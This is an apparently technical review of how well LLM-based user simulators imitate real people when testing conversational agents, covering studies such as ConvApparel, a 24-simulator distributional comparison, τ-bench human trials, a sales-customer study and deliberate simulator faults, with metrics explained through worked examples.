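MirrorBench's assistant follows a recorded conversation, so the benchmark can't show how users would react to a different assistant. Developers need to know this because they use simulators to test agents that no customer has used yet. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) studied these reactions in *ConvApparel* by having people shop with two recommenders, one of them deliberately bad.

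*ConvApparel* collected 4,146 conversations with 897 paid participants, who looked for items such as shoes or coats as if shopping for themselves. A recommender answered each message with text and up to 12 products. The participants didn't know there were two recommenders, according to Google's summary of the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). About 80% of the tasks went to the good one, which was told to be helpful and brief.

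The bad recommender had instructions to misread a keyword slightly, dwell on the customer's least important requirement, return to questions the customer had already answered, and add fun facts. Its product search was also worse, because it used only part of the information about each item. In one conversation, a customer asked for black heels without straps for a wedding. The recommender asked about heel height and remarked that the tallest heels on record were over a foot high.

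After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn and how likely they would have been to buy something. They reported satisfaction 38% of the time with the good recommender and 23% with the bad one, and frustration 6% of the time with the good one and 16% with the bad one. They accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad one, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

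These reports also show how hard it is to infer a user's feelings from a transcript. Meshi and colleagues compared them with the ratings of an LLM judge and of people who only read the conversations. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Ratings compared | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and the participant | 0.165 | 0.168 |
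| Human reader and the participant | 0.155 | 0.120 |
| LLM judge and human reader | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The judge and the readers agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the person who had the conversation. Researchers often validate a judge by comparing it with human annotators, as Hathidara and colleagues did. That comparison can show that the judge assesses a transcript as other people would, but not that it correctly identifies whether the user was satisfied.

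### How three kinds of simulator compared

Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Gemini models. The first was prompted. The second also received the three most similar human conversations from the dataset before writing each message, a method called in-context learning. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each recommender.

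They compared the simulators with people on 11 measures of behaviour, some of which an LLM judge extracted from the text. To compare whole distributions and not just averages, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of people but only 20% of simulated users have finished by the third turn, the gap at that point is 0.5. These are some of the results with the good recommender, where lower is better:

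| Measure | Prompted | In-context examples | Fine-tuned | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.791 | 0.343 | 0.622 | 0.033 |
| Words written | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.230 | 0.045 |
| Turns with a question | 0.442 | 0.242 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.095 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.074 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.079 |

Human data brought the simulators closer to people on most measures. The simulator given examples was closer than the prompted one on nine of the 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on eight. The last column gives a baseline, the slight difference between two random groups of people. Most of the simulators' errors are many times larger than this, so random variation between samples can't explain them.

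The KS statistic can show that simulated conversations are too long, but it compares only one measure at a time. A simulator could match people on length and on the number of questions, yet ask its questions at odd points in the conversation. To catch such problems, Meshi and colleagues trained a discriminator on the human conversations and 3,549 simulated ones. The human-likeness score is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the user is human.

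The discriminator was right 99% of the time on conversations it had not seen, and the simulators' average score was 0.004. Before training, the same model was right only 57% of the time. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92%, so word choice alone is enough to identify most simulated users. Meshi and Goldman mention flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking as other clues.

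An average score of 0.004 is too close to zero to show which simulator is best. Meshi and colleagues therefore trained separate discriminators on prompted and fine-tuned conversations, and tested each on the other kind. The discriminator trained on fine-tuned users identified prompted ones almost perfectly. The one trained on prompted users gave fine-tuned users an average human-likeness score of 0.963, while a discriminator trained on fine-tuned users gave them 0. This suggests that fine-tuning removes the obvious signs of a prompted model but leaves subtler ones. A human-likeness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which simulators the discriminator was trained on.

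### Meeting a recommender it wasn't trained on

A simulator can imitate satisfied shoppers without having learned what would annoy them. Meshi and colleagues test for this flaw with a method they call counterfactual validation. They give the simulator data from only one of two recommenders, let it talk to the other, and compare it with the people who used that second recommender.

The prompted simulator needed no training data, and its instructions already told it to become more negative if it made no progress and to leave if it was annoyed. They also said that real users usually keep their messages short. Even so, Meshi and Goldman report that it stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad recommender. The simulators that had human data only from the good recommender showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions. These are the KS statistics with the bad recommender, along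 with those of the simulator fine-tuned on data from both:

| Measure | Prompted | Examples, good recommender only | Fine-tuned, good recommender only | Fine-tuned, both recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.673 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| Turns with a question | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
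| Recommendations rejected | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.108 |

The simulator given examples from the good recommender and the one fine-tuned on its data were both much closer to people than the prompted simulator. Meshi and colleagues write that examples generalised better than fine-tuning, but in their results the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people on eight of the 11 measures. In the reverse test, a simulator given examples from the bad recommender was tested with the good one, and it was closer to people than the prompted simulator on nine measures.

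In the last column, the simulator trained on conversations with the bad recommender was further from people than the one trained without them. This is odd because more relevant data shouldn't make a simulator worse, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. The advantage over prompting is large enough to hold despite such variation, but the ranking of the other methods may not hold.

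A simulator can also closely match people's behavior with the bad recommender without having adapted to it. For example, a simulated shopper who was frustrated 16% of the time with any recommender would match people in the bad condition. It is better to compare how much frustration changes between conditions. People's frustration rose from about 6% to 16%, so a faithful simulator's should too.

The study covers only one kind of bad agent, so it doesn't show how the simulators would react to one that was rude or slow, or that charged the wrong card. The participants' reactions may also have been milder than those of real customers, because they were paid to take part and knew they were testing a prototype that might work badly. *Controllable User Simulation* describes a second collection, ConvApparel-V2, which follows the same procedure.

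### Realistic users who are too alike

A simulator can write realistic conversations and still misrepresent users as a group. Suppose that half of the people who ask an assistant for help with code describe what they want in detail, 30% paste an error message and wait, and 20% give terse orders. If a simulator plays these three kinds of user 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, terse users appear only a quarter as often as they should. A judge who reads one conversation at a time would miss this, because every simulated user behaves like some real one.

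This matters if the assistant serves some users better than others. Suppose it succeeds with 90% of the detailed users, 80% of those who paste errors and 30% of the terse ones. Its overall success rate would then be 75% with people but 84.5% with the simulator.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured this kind of error in 24 simulators. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each simulator the same users' goals. A language model then described how the user behaved in each real and simulated conversation, covering six facets:

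- how the user makes requests
- how the user responds to the assistant's answers
- what background the user gives, and when
- communication style, such as tone, length and politeness
- the function of each message, in a sentence
- the function of each message, as labels from a fixed list, such as "inform" or "negate"

The model was instructed to leave out the topic, so that two people who wrote equally curt messages about different programs would get similar descriptions. An embedding model turned each description into a vector, and the k-means algorithm sorted the real and simulated vectors into 500 clusters, each representing one way of behaving. The final step compares how the real and simulated conversations are spread over the clusters.

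### Measuring the gap

Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

In the coding example, this gives

0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) = −0.168 + 0.055 + 0.277 ≈ 0.16

using natural logarithms. Most of it comes from the terse users, because forward KL becomes large when the simulator rarely does something that people often do. If the simulator never played a terse user, the forward KL would be infinite.

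Backward KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.3) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.2) = 0.236 − 0.046 − 0.069 ≈ 0.12

It becomes large when the simulator often does something that people rarely do. Here, most of it comes from the surplus of detailed users.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence covers both kinds of error. It compares P and Q with their average, M, and takes the mean of the two results:

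JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example, M is 0.6, 0.275 and 0.125. The two KL terms are 0.029 and 0.038, so the JS divergence is 0.034. JS divergence is always finite because M is zero only where both distributions are zero, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Mehri and colleagues smooth the shares before calculating KL to avoid infinite values from empty clusters, so their KL figures aren't on the same scale as the example's.

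### Results for 24 simulators

Mehri and colleagues estimated the divergence to expect between real users by matching each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The JS divergence between the two sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations in each set, random sampling alone would produce about that much divergence, so the two sets of people were nearly indistinguishable.

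| Users | Coding, forward KL | Coding, backward KL | Coding, JS | Writing, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
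| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, the best simulator diverged from real users almost nine times as much as real users diverged from each other. All 24 simulators did worse on writing. Larger models were not reliably better, and Llama 3.1 8B was closer to people than Llama 3.3 70B on both tasks.

UserLM-8B was the closest to real users on writing, but it trained on WildChat, and its training data overlaps with the test conversations, so it may have learned from some of the users it was supposed to resemble. HumanLM-Opinion did not have this advantage because it trained on opinions from Reddit, yet it practically tied with the best models on coding. It did far worse in Gul and colleagues' test, which counted a conversation as valid only if it was both complete and natural. These results are compatible because Mehri and colleagues' descriptions leave out most of the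 wording that a detector would notice, so a simulator can resemble people in a reasonable variety of ways and still be easy to recognise.

The separate facets show where the errors come from. These are the JS divergences for coding:

| Facet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B | Other real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.126 | 0.229 | 0.039 |
| Background | 0.202 | 0.242 | 0.029 |
| Responses | 0.279 | 0.408 | 0.032 |
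| Communication style | 0.550 | 0.356 | 0.028 |
| Function of each message, described | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.026 |
| Function of each message, labelled | 0.676 | 0.505 | 0.321 |

Gemini asked for things much as people did, but its communication style was very different. UserLM-8B resembled people more in its communication style than in how it asked for things, which fits its training on human messages. The last facet is less informative than the others because even two sets of real users differed considerably on it.

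Mehri and colleagues also looked for words typical of the clusters dominated by either real or simulated users. On coding tasks, Gemini produced too few terse, businesslike and commanding users, and too many who were enthusiastic, said hello and goodbye, and thanked the assistant. It did reproduce users who reject a solution, ask for an alternative or point out an error.

### How far to trust the clusters

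To check that the clusters were meaningful, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The ranking of the simulators changed little with a different embedding model (rank correlations of 0.80 or more), a different clustering method (0.95 or more), or between 50 and 2,000 clusters (0.94 or more).

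The descriptions matter much more. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead, most simulators had a JS divergence below 0.1 on coding, and UserLM-8B came last with 0.170. They argue that these scores mostly reflect shared topics and vocabulary, since every simulator receives the real user's goal. This is plausible, but using descriptions makes the results depend on how well one language model describes behaviour, as they acknowledge.

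Part of the gap may also come from the assistant. The real users talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated users to a Qwen3.5 model, and people would probably behave differently with that model too. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference, so 0.028 may be too strict a target. Having some people pursue the same goals with the Qwen model would show how much of the gap remains once both groups use the same assistant.

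Comparing distributions can't show whether the simulator gives each behaviour to the right users, either. If it made a random 20% of its users terse, it would match a real share of 20% even if real users were terse mainly when reporting errors. A developer may also want some behaviours to be more common than in reality, for example when testing how an agent handles abusive customers.

### Mixing simulators

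If two simulators have opposite biases, a developer can reduce the error by choosing between them at random for each conversation. In the coding example, a second simulator might play the three kinds of user 30%, 35% and 35% of the time. Using each simulator for half of the conversations would give 50%, 30% and 20%, exactly the human shares.

Mehri and colleagues found much smaller gains with real simulators. These are the JS divergences:

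| Mixture | Coding, better of the two alone | Coding, mixed | Writing, better of the two alone | Writing, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

An equal mixture of two models can never have a higher JS divergence from real users than the average of the two, so the useful comparison is with the better model. Mixing Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave a lower divergence than either model alone on both tasks, but on coding this closed only about a tenth of the gap between Gemini and real users. Adding Claude Haiku to gemma gave a higher divergence than gemma alone.

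Most simulators are too similar for mixing them to help much. In 30% of pairs of simulators, the JS divergence was below 0.10, far less than between any simulator and people. UserLM-8B differed most from the others, with an average divergence of 0.41, so it can supply behaviour that prompted models lack. Developers who mix simulators should therefore choose ones with different weaknesses, such as a prompted model that makes requests realistically and a fine-tuned one that writes more like a person.

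## Testing whether an agent scores the same with simulated users and with people

A developer who tests an agent on simulated customers wants to know how it would do with real ones. If the simulated customers write and behave like real ones, that is only indirect evidence. A direct test keeps the agent, tasks and scoring fixed, replaces the simulator with people, and compares how the two groups behave, how often the agent succeeds with each, and how each rates it.

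Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on all 165 τ-bench tasks. Their 451 participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific. Each read the instruction that normally goes to the simulator, played the customer it described in a chat window, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task once, making 495 conversations, so the researchers could also measure how much one group of people differs from another. The people and the 31 simulators all talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2.

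The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and at most 77.8% with a simulator, and the gap is probably not due to chance. A different sample of people could easily have moved the human figure by about four points either way, but not by 14. In one task, where the customer wants to return an air purifier, a participant answered the agent's request for identification with just a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three.

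The agent scored higher with most general-purpose models as simulated users than it did with people. It scored lower with the four models trained to simulate users or write like people, including UserLM-8B and HumanLM-Opinion. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to these models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism. For example, UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

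### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D scores compare behaviour. D1 covers communication style, such as length and politeness. D2 covers how much information the customer gives and how early. D3 covers clarification, including hedging, questions and pushback. D4 covers reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan. ECE compares the agent's success rates, and Eval compares the ratings in the survey.

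Each D score is an average over several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the human value, the score for that measure is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages and people did in 29.0% of theirs, which gives 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 = 6.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 = 47.6.

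The coefficient depends on the ratio of the two values, so a rare habit counts as much as a common one. In a smaller test, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so this habit scores 0 despite the small difference.

The measures match words and patterns, so "instead" counts as a sign that the customer has changed plans, even if the customer is only asking for a red suitcase instead of a blue one. D4 also covers every message, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent, so it can't show how a customer reacts to a particular error.

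### Comparing success at each level of difficulty

Overall success rates can match by accident, if a simulator makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Outcome calibration avoids some of this by comparing success at each level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins according to how often the agent completed them, averaged over all the simulators. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

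ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| Average success over all simulators | Tasks | With people | With this simulator | Gap × share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
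| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The calibration error is 0.15. The overall success rate is 59% with people and 68% with the simulator. This nine-point gap is smaller than the calibration error because errors on hard tasks partly cancel errors on easier ones in the overall rates. The calibration error can still miss errors on individual tasks that cancel within a bin.

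These are some of the results. The first row compares the groups of participants with each other:

| User | D1 style | D2 information | D3 clarification | D4 errors | Eval | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
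| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, well below the 92.7 for people. HumanLM-Opinion, which trained on Reddit opinions, came last with 46.9.

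A high index does not guarantee an accurate success rate for the agent, because calibration is only a sixth of the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was the same as the error between two groups of people, although it wrote very little like a customer. Its result may be partly luck, since it had the lowest error of 31 simulators. GPT-5.1 matched people's reactions to errors better than any other model, but its calibration error was twice Claude's. A developer who mainly needs a success rate should look at the calibration error separately.

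### When the comparison mixes two agents

Calibration is meaningful only if the people and the simulators talked to the same agent. Phan and colleagues, who trained MIMESIS, report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people on τ-bench, the same rate that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-5.2. The two papers also give people the same calibration error and, after rounding, the same scores on all four behaviour dimensions. Phan and colleagues leave the survey ratings out of their version of the index because they had no human ratings to compare with. They appear to have reused the earlier human conversations. If so, they are comparing people who talked to GPT-5.2 with simulators that talked to GPT-5.5.

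This could change their conclusion considerably. The GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when frontier models played the customer. If its true success rate with people were 75% instead of the measured 63.6%, those models would inflate the rate by 7 to 9 points instead of 19 to 21. The trained simulators, which came within 10.3 points of 63.6%, might then be harder to serve than real customers.

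Zhou and colleagues show that a simulator's calibration error can depend heavily on the agent. They replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent for five of the simulators and kept the same human data. This change alone cut the GPT-3.5 Turbo simulator's calibration error from 0.339 to 0.105. The order of the five simulators stayed largely the same, but Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute scores with those from GPT-5.2. MIMESIS-9B's calibration error of 0.069, the lowest in Phan and colleagues' comparison, is in doubt for the same reason unless its conversations also used GPT-5.2 as the agent.

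### Ratings from customers and from models

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated it on questions such as how efficient it was, how human it seemed, and whether they would use it again. Zhou and colleagues had models rate the same conversations. Most models' ratings differed from people's by about a quarter of the scale on average. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete.

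The human score of 97.4 for Eval is hard to interpret because it implies that groups of people differed by only 2.6% of the scale. People who had separate conversations would rarely agree that closely about each task on scales with three to five options. The score may therefore come from comparing group averages, in which case it exaggerates how much worse the models' ratings are.

Participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's own scoring program. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Participants can be wrong because they can't see the database, so they may be happy with a refund that went to the wrong card. The program can also be wrong, since it may fail an agent that solved the problem in an acceptable way missing from the answer key. A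 developer who compares an agent's success with people to its success with simulators should use the same scorer for both.

### Asking for a more realistic customer

Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite the simulator's prompt. The new prompt told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 25 airline tasks and 25 shop tasks:

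| Measure | People | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Share of words in the first two messages (%) | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Uncertain messages (%) | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Messages with a dash (%) | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |
| Emotional messages (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and revealed its information more slowly, as people do. But it also became too uncertain, and it showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. The agent's success rate with the simulator moved further from its success rate with people. This was only one prompt tested on 50 tasks, so other prompts might work, but the result shows why a developer should measure calibration again after making a simulator seem more human. Kantharuban and Mueller's tests of personas on τ²-bench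 support the same conclusion.

### Which people the simulator stands in for

An agent's success rate with people also depends on who takes part. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The agent succeeded less often with simulated customers than with people on the hardest tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones.

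The way researchers sort the tasks may explain part of this pattern. If a task counts as hard because the agent did badly on it with simulators, some tasks will count as hard only through bad luck. Scores on those tasks would then be higher with people even if the simulators were unbiased. Sorting the tasks by the results of a separate set of runs would reduce this problem.

The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap grew with age. The simulators were also least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so they are a poor way to measure how much worse the agent serves some people.

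An average can hide both problems. Suppose an agent has a 70% success rate with most customers but only 50% with the remaining tenth. Its overall success rate is 68%. A simulator could match that rate exactly while behaving like the majority in every conversation, and the developer would not see the 20-point gap.

Zhou and colleagues' participants were a narrower group. All lived in the United States, 89% spoke English as their main language, and 66% were White. The researchers also had GPT-5 discard conversations in which a participant seemed to play the role badly or answer the survey carelessly. One researcher checked 51 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that should have passed. If this filter tends to remove people who are confused or give up easily, the remaining participants will be more orderly than real customers.

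The participants' chat window also showed some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas τ-bench's simulated users see only its messages. A participant who saw the agent looking up the wrong order might object sooner than a simulated user would.

### Customers who can decide not to buy

A real customer might decide that returning a bottle isn't worth the trouble, but a participant instructed to return it has little reason to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with people spending their own money. The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. In 793 of them, the parent went on to pay.

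Chen stopped each sampled conversation at up to three points and had a simulator write the parent's next message. The simulator knew the parent's profile and the real conversation so far. Another model then placed the real and simulated messages on a scale of interest:

| Level | Customer's state |
|---|---|
| 0 | Resisting |
| 1 | Exploring |
| 2 | Engaging |
| 3 | Considering a purchase |
| 4 | Deciding to buy |

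If the real parent wrote "Busy" (level 0) and the simulator wrote "How much?" (level 3), the error is +3. These are the average errors, with the parents divided according to whether they eventually paid:

| Simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

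Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real parents' messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of Claude's. Claude was considering a purchase in 40.1% of its messages, compared with 21.9% for the parents. Both were about to buy in 4.3% of their messages, so Claude did not exaggerate how often non-buyers came close to buying.

Telling Claude that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive reduced the average error from +0.24 to −0.04. But Claude then showed too little interest when playing buyers, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, and that a simulator should bring this difference to zero.

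That target is too strict, because the simulator's input doesn't include whether the parent eventually buys. Suppose that, after the same conversation, half of the parents reply at level 3 and later buy, while the other half reply at level 1 and don't. A perfect simulator would also reply at level 3 half the time and level 1 half the time, for an average of 2. That average is one level too low for the buyers and one level too high for the non-buyers, so the two errors differ by 2 levels even though the simulator reproduced the mix of replies exactly.

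The simulator that was allowed to lose interest shows this same pattern, with a small error in each direction and an average close to zero. It may therefore be much better than Chen suggests. The ordinary simulators showed too much interest when playing either group, so not knowing the outcome can't fully explain their errors.

The measure of how customers respond to sales tactics doesn't have this problem, because it compares real and simulated customers after the same messages from the agent, whatever happened later. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of the real parents were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of the simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who used this simulator to choose between sales agents would therefore tend to favour the pushier one.

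The study can't measure people who stop replying, because it compares messages only at points where the parent did reply. Chen also uses models to label the customers' interest and doesn't check those labels against human ones, although a model from another developer gave similar results. Other businesses could repeat the test if they keep records of what customers did after talking to an agent.

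### Putting agents in the right order

Developers often don't need an accurate success rate, only to know which of several agents is best. A simulator that adds 10 points to every agent's score would still identify the best one. SimulatorArena checks whether simulated users' ratings of AI assistants agree with human ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, its main finding is that the ratings agree more closely when the simulator has a profile of the user, though they also cite the paper as evidence that a profile alone is unreliable.

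*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, from November 2026, proposes checking simulators at three levels. Tests with simulated users should rank agents in the right order. Simulated users as a group should behave like real users. A simulated user who stands in for a particular person should keep that person's goal, requirements and manner. The researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. Each simulator played the people from those sessions with new agents.

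To rank the agents, an LLM judge labels the user's reactions, and each agent's score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions

If users accept an agent's work six times, stop once, correct it twice, reject it once and ask for additions twice, the agent scores (6 + 1 − 2 − 1) / 12 = 0.33. The researchers ranked nine agents this way with each simulator and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

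They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which here is the share of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. SimulatorArena's simulator had the highest agreement, at 0.67 (30 pairs right, six wrong). The researchers' own simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.44 (26 right, 10 wrong). With so few agents, that difference could be due to chance.

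The ranking score in the next table, out of 100, also takes account of how far apart the agents are. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three:

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Users as a group | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Researchers' own, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
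| Researchers' own, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at everything. MIMESIS-9B matched users as a group fairly well but did worst at ranking agents, which is what many developers would use it for. It may have been at a disadvantage because it received only a goal and the agent's messages, while the researchers' own simulators were designed to use a full profile and the files the agent produced.

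Simulated users can make agent rankings unreliable. In one example, the simulated user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced image files for the logo and banner, while another only gave instructions for making them in a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its reactions gave no reason to rank the first agent higher.

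The reference ranking is also limited because it is based on the same judge's assessments of real conversations, not the users' own ratings. Meshi and colleagues found that such judges agree poorly with shoppers' own reports of how they felt. A simulator could therefore reproduce the reference ranking without showing which agent satisfied people most.

### Giving simulators deliberate faults

The researchers also tested whether existing measures would notice a bad simulator. They gave a simulator ten different faults, one at a time, and had it replay the same sessions with and without each fault. A measure detected a fault if it gave the faulty version reliably lower scores. They also showed people pairs of conversations and had them pick out the faulty one. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

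| Fault | What the simulated user does | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses the errors of one particular agent | 53 |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Keeps asking for corrections even when the work is good | 51 |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | 66 |
| Early stop | Leaves after about half as many turns as the real user | 51 |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | 50 |
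| Different goal | Steers the agent towards another product | 57 |
| Forgotten requirements | Stops insisting on things the real user required | 53 |
| New writing style | Becomes very formal, for example | 57 |
| Debugging | Finds and fixes the agent's mistakes | 51 |
| New language | Switches language after the first message | 68 |

Human raters were right only 56% of the time overall, so reading a sample of conversations may not reveal a simulator that favours one agent or does part of the agent's work. However, a sudden change of language should be easy to spot, so the raters' 68% accuracy on it suggests that they were careless or unsure what to look for.

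The measures from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults. Those from two other projects, VISTA and SWE-Together, detected five and six. None of them detected favouritism, which could directly change which agent wins. All three tended to give higher overall scores to simulators that approved broken work than to the normal simulator, which scored higher in only 29% to 37% of the paired comparisons. SWE-Together's measures, for example, penalise a conversation for each correction the user makes, so a user who accepts everything scores well.

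The researchers' measures detected all ten faults, but this was not an independent test, since they designed the measures with these faults in mind. A fault also counted as detected if just one measure fell reliably, even by a small amount. The ranking measure almost always detected the bias when all of the favoured agent's conversations came from the biased simulator, but it was barely better than guessing when only a tenth of them did.

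One fault, stopping too early, improved the researchers' score for users as a group. The normal simulator talked for longer than real users did, so stopping early brought its conversations closer to the real length. A developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the simulator that left before checking the agent's work.

It can also be unclear whether a change is a fault. A real user who wanted a YouTube channel chose alternate history as its topic, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The researchers' judge called this a major departure from the user's goal, but VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks. But the real user had picked the topic from the agent's suggestions, and might have chosen something else if a new agent had offered different ones.

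### A small check with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people attempt a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. This set should cover each domain and include both easy and hard tasks.

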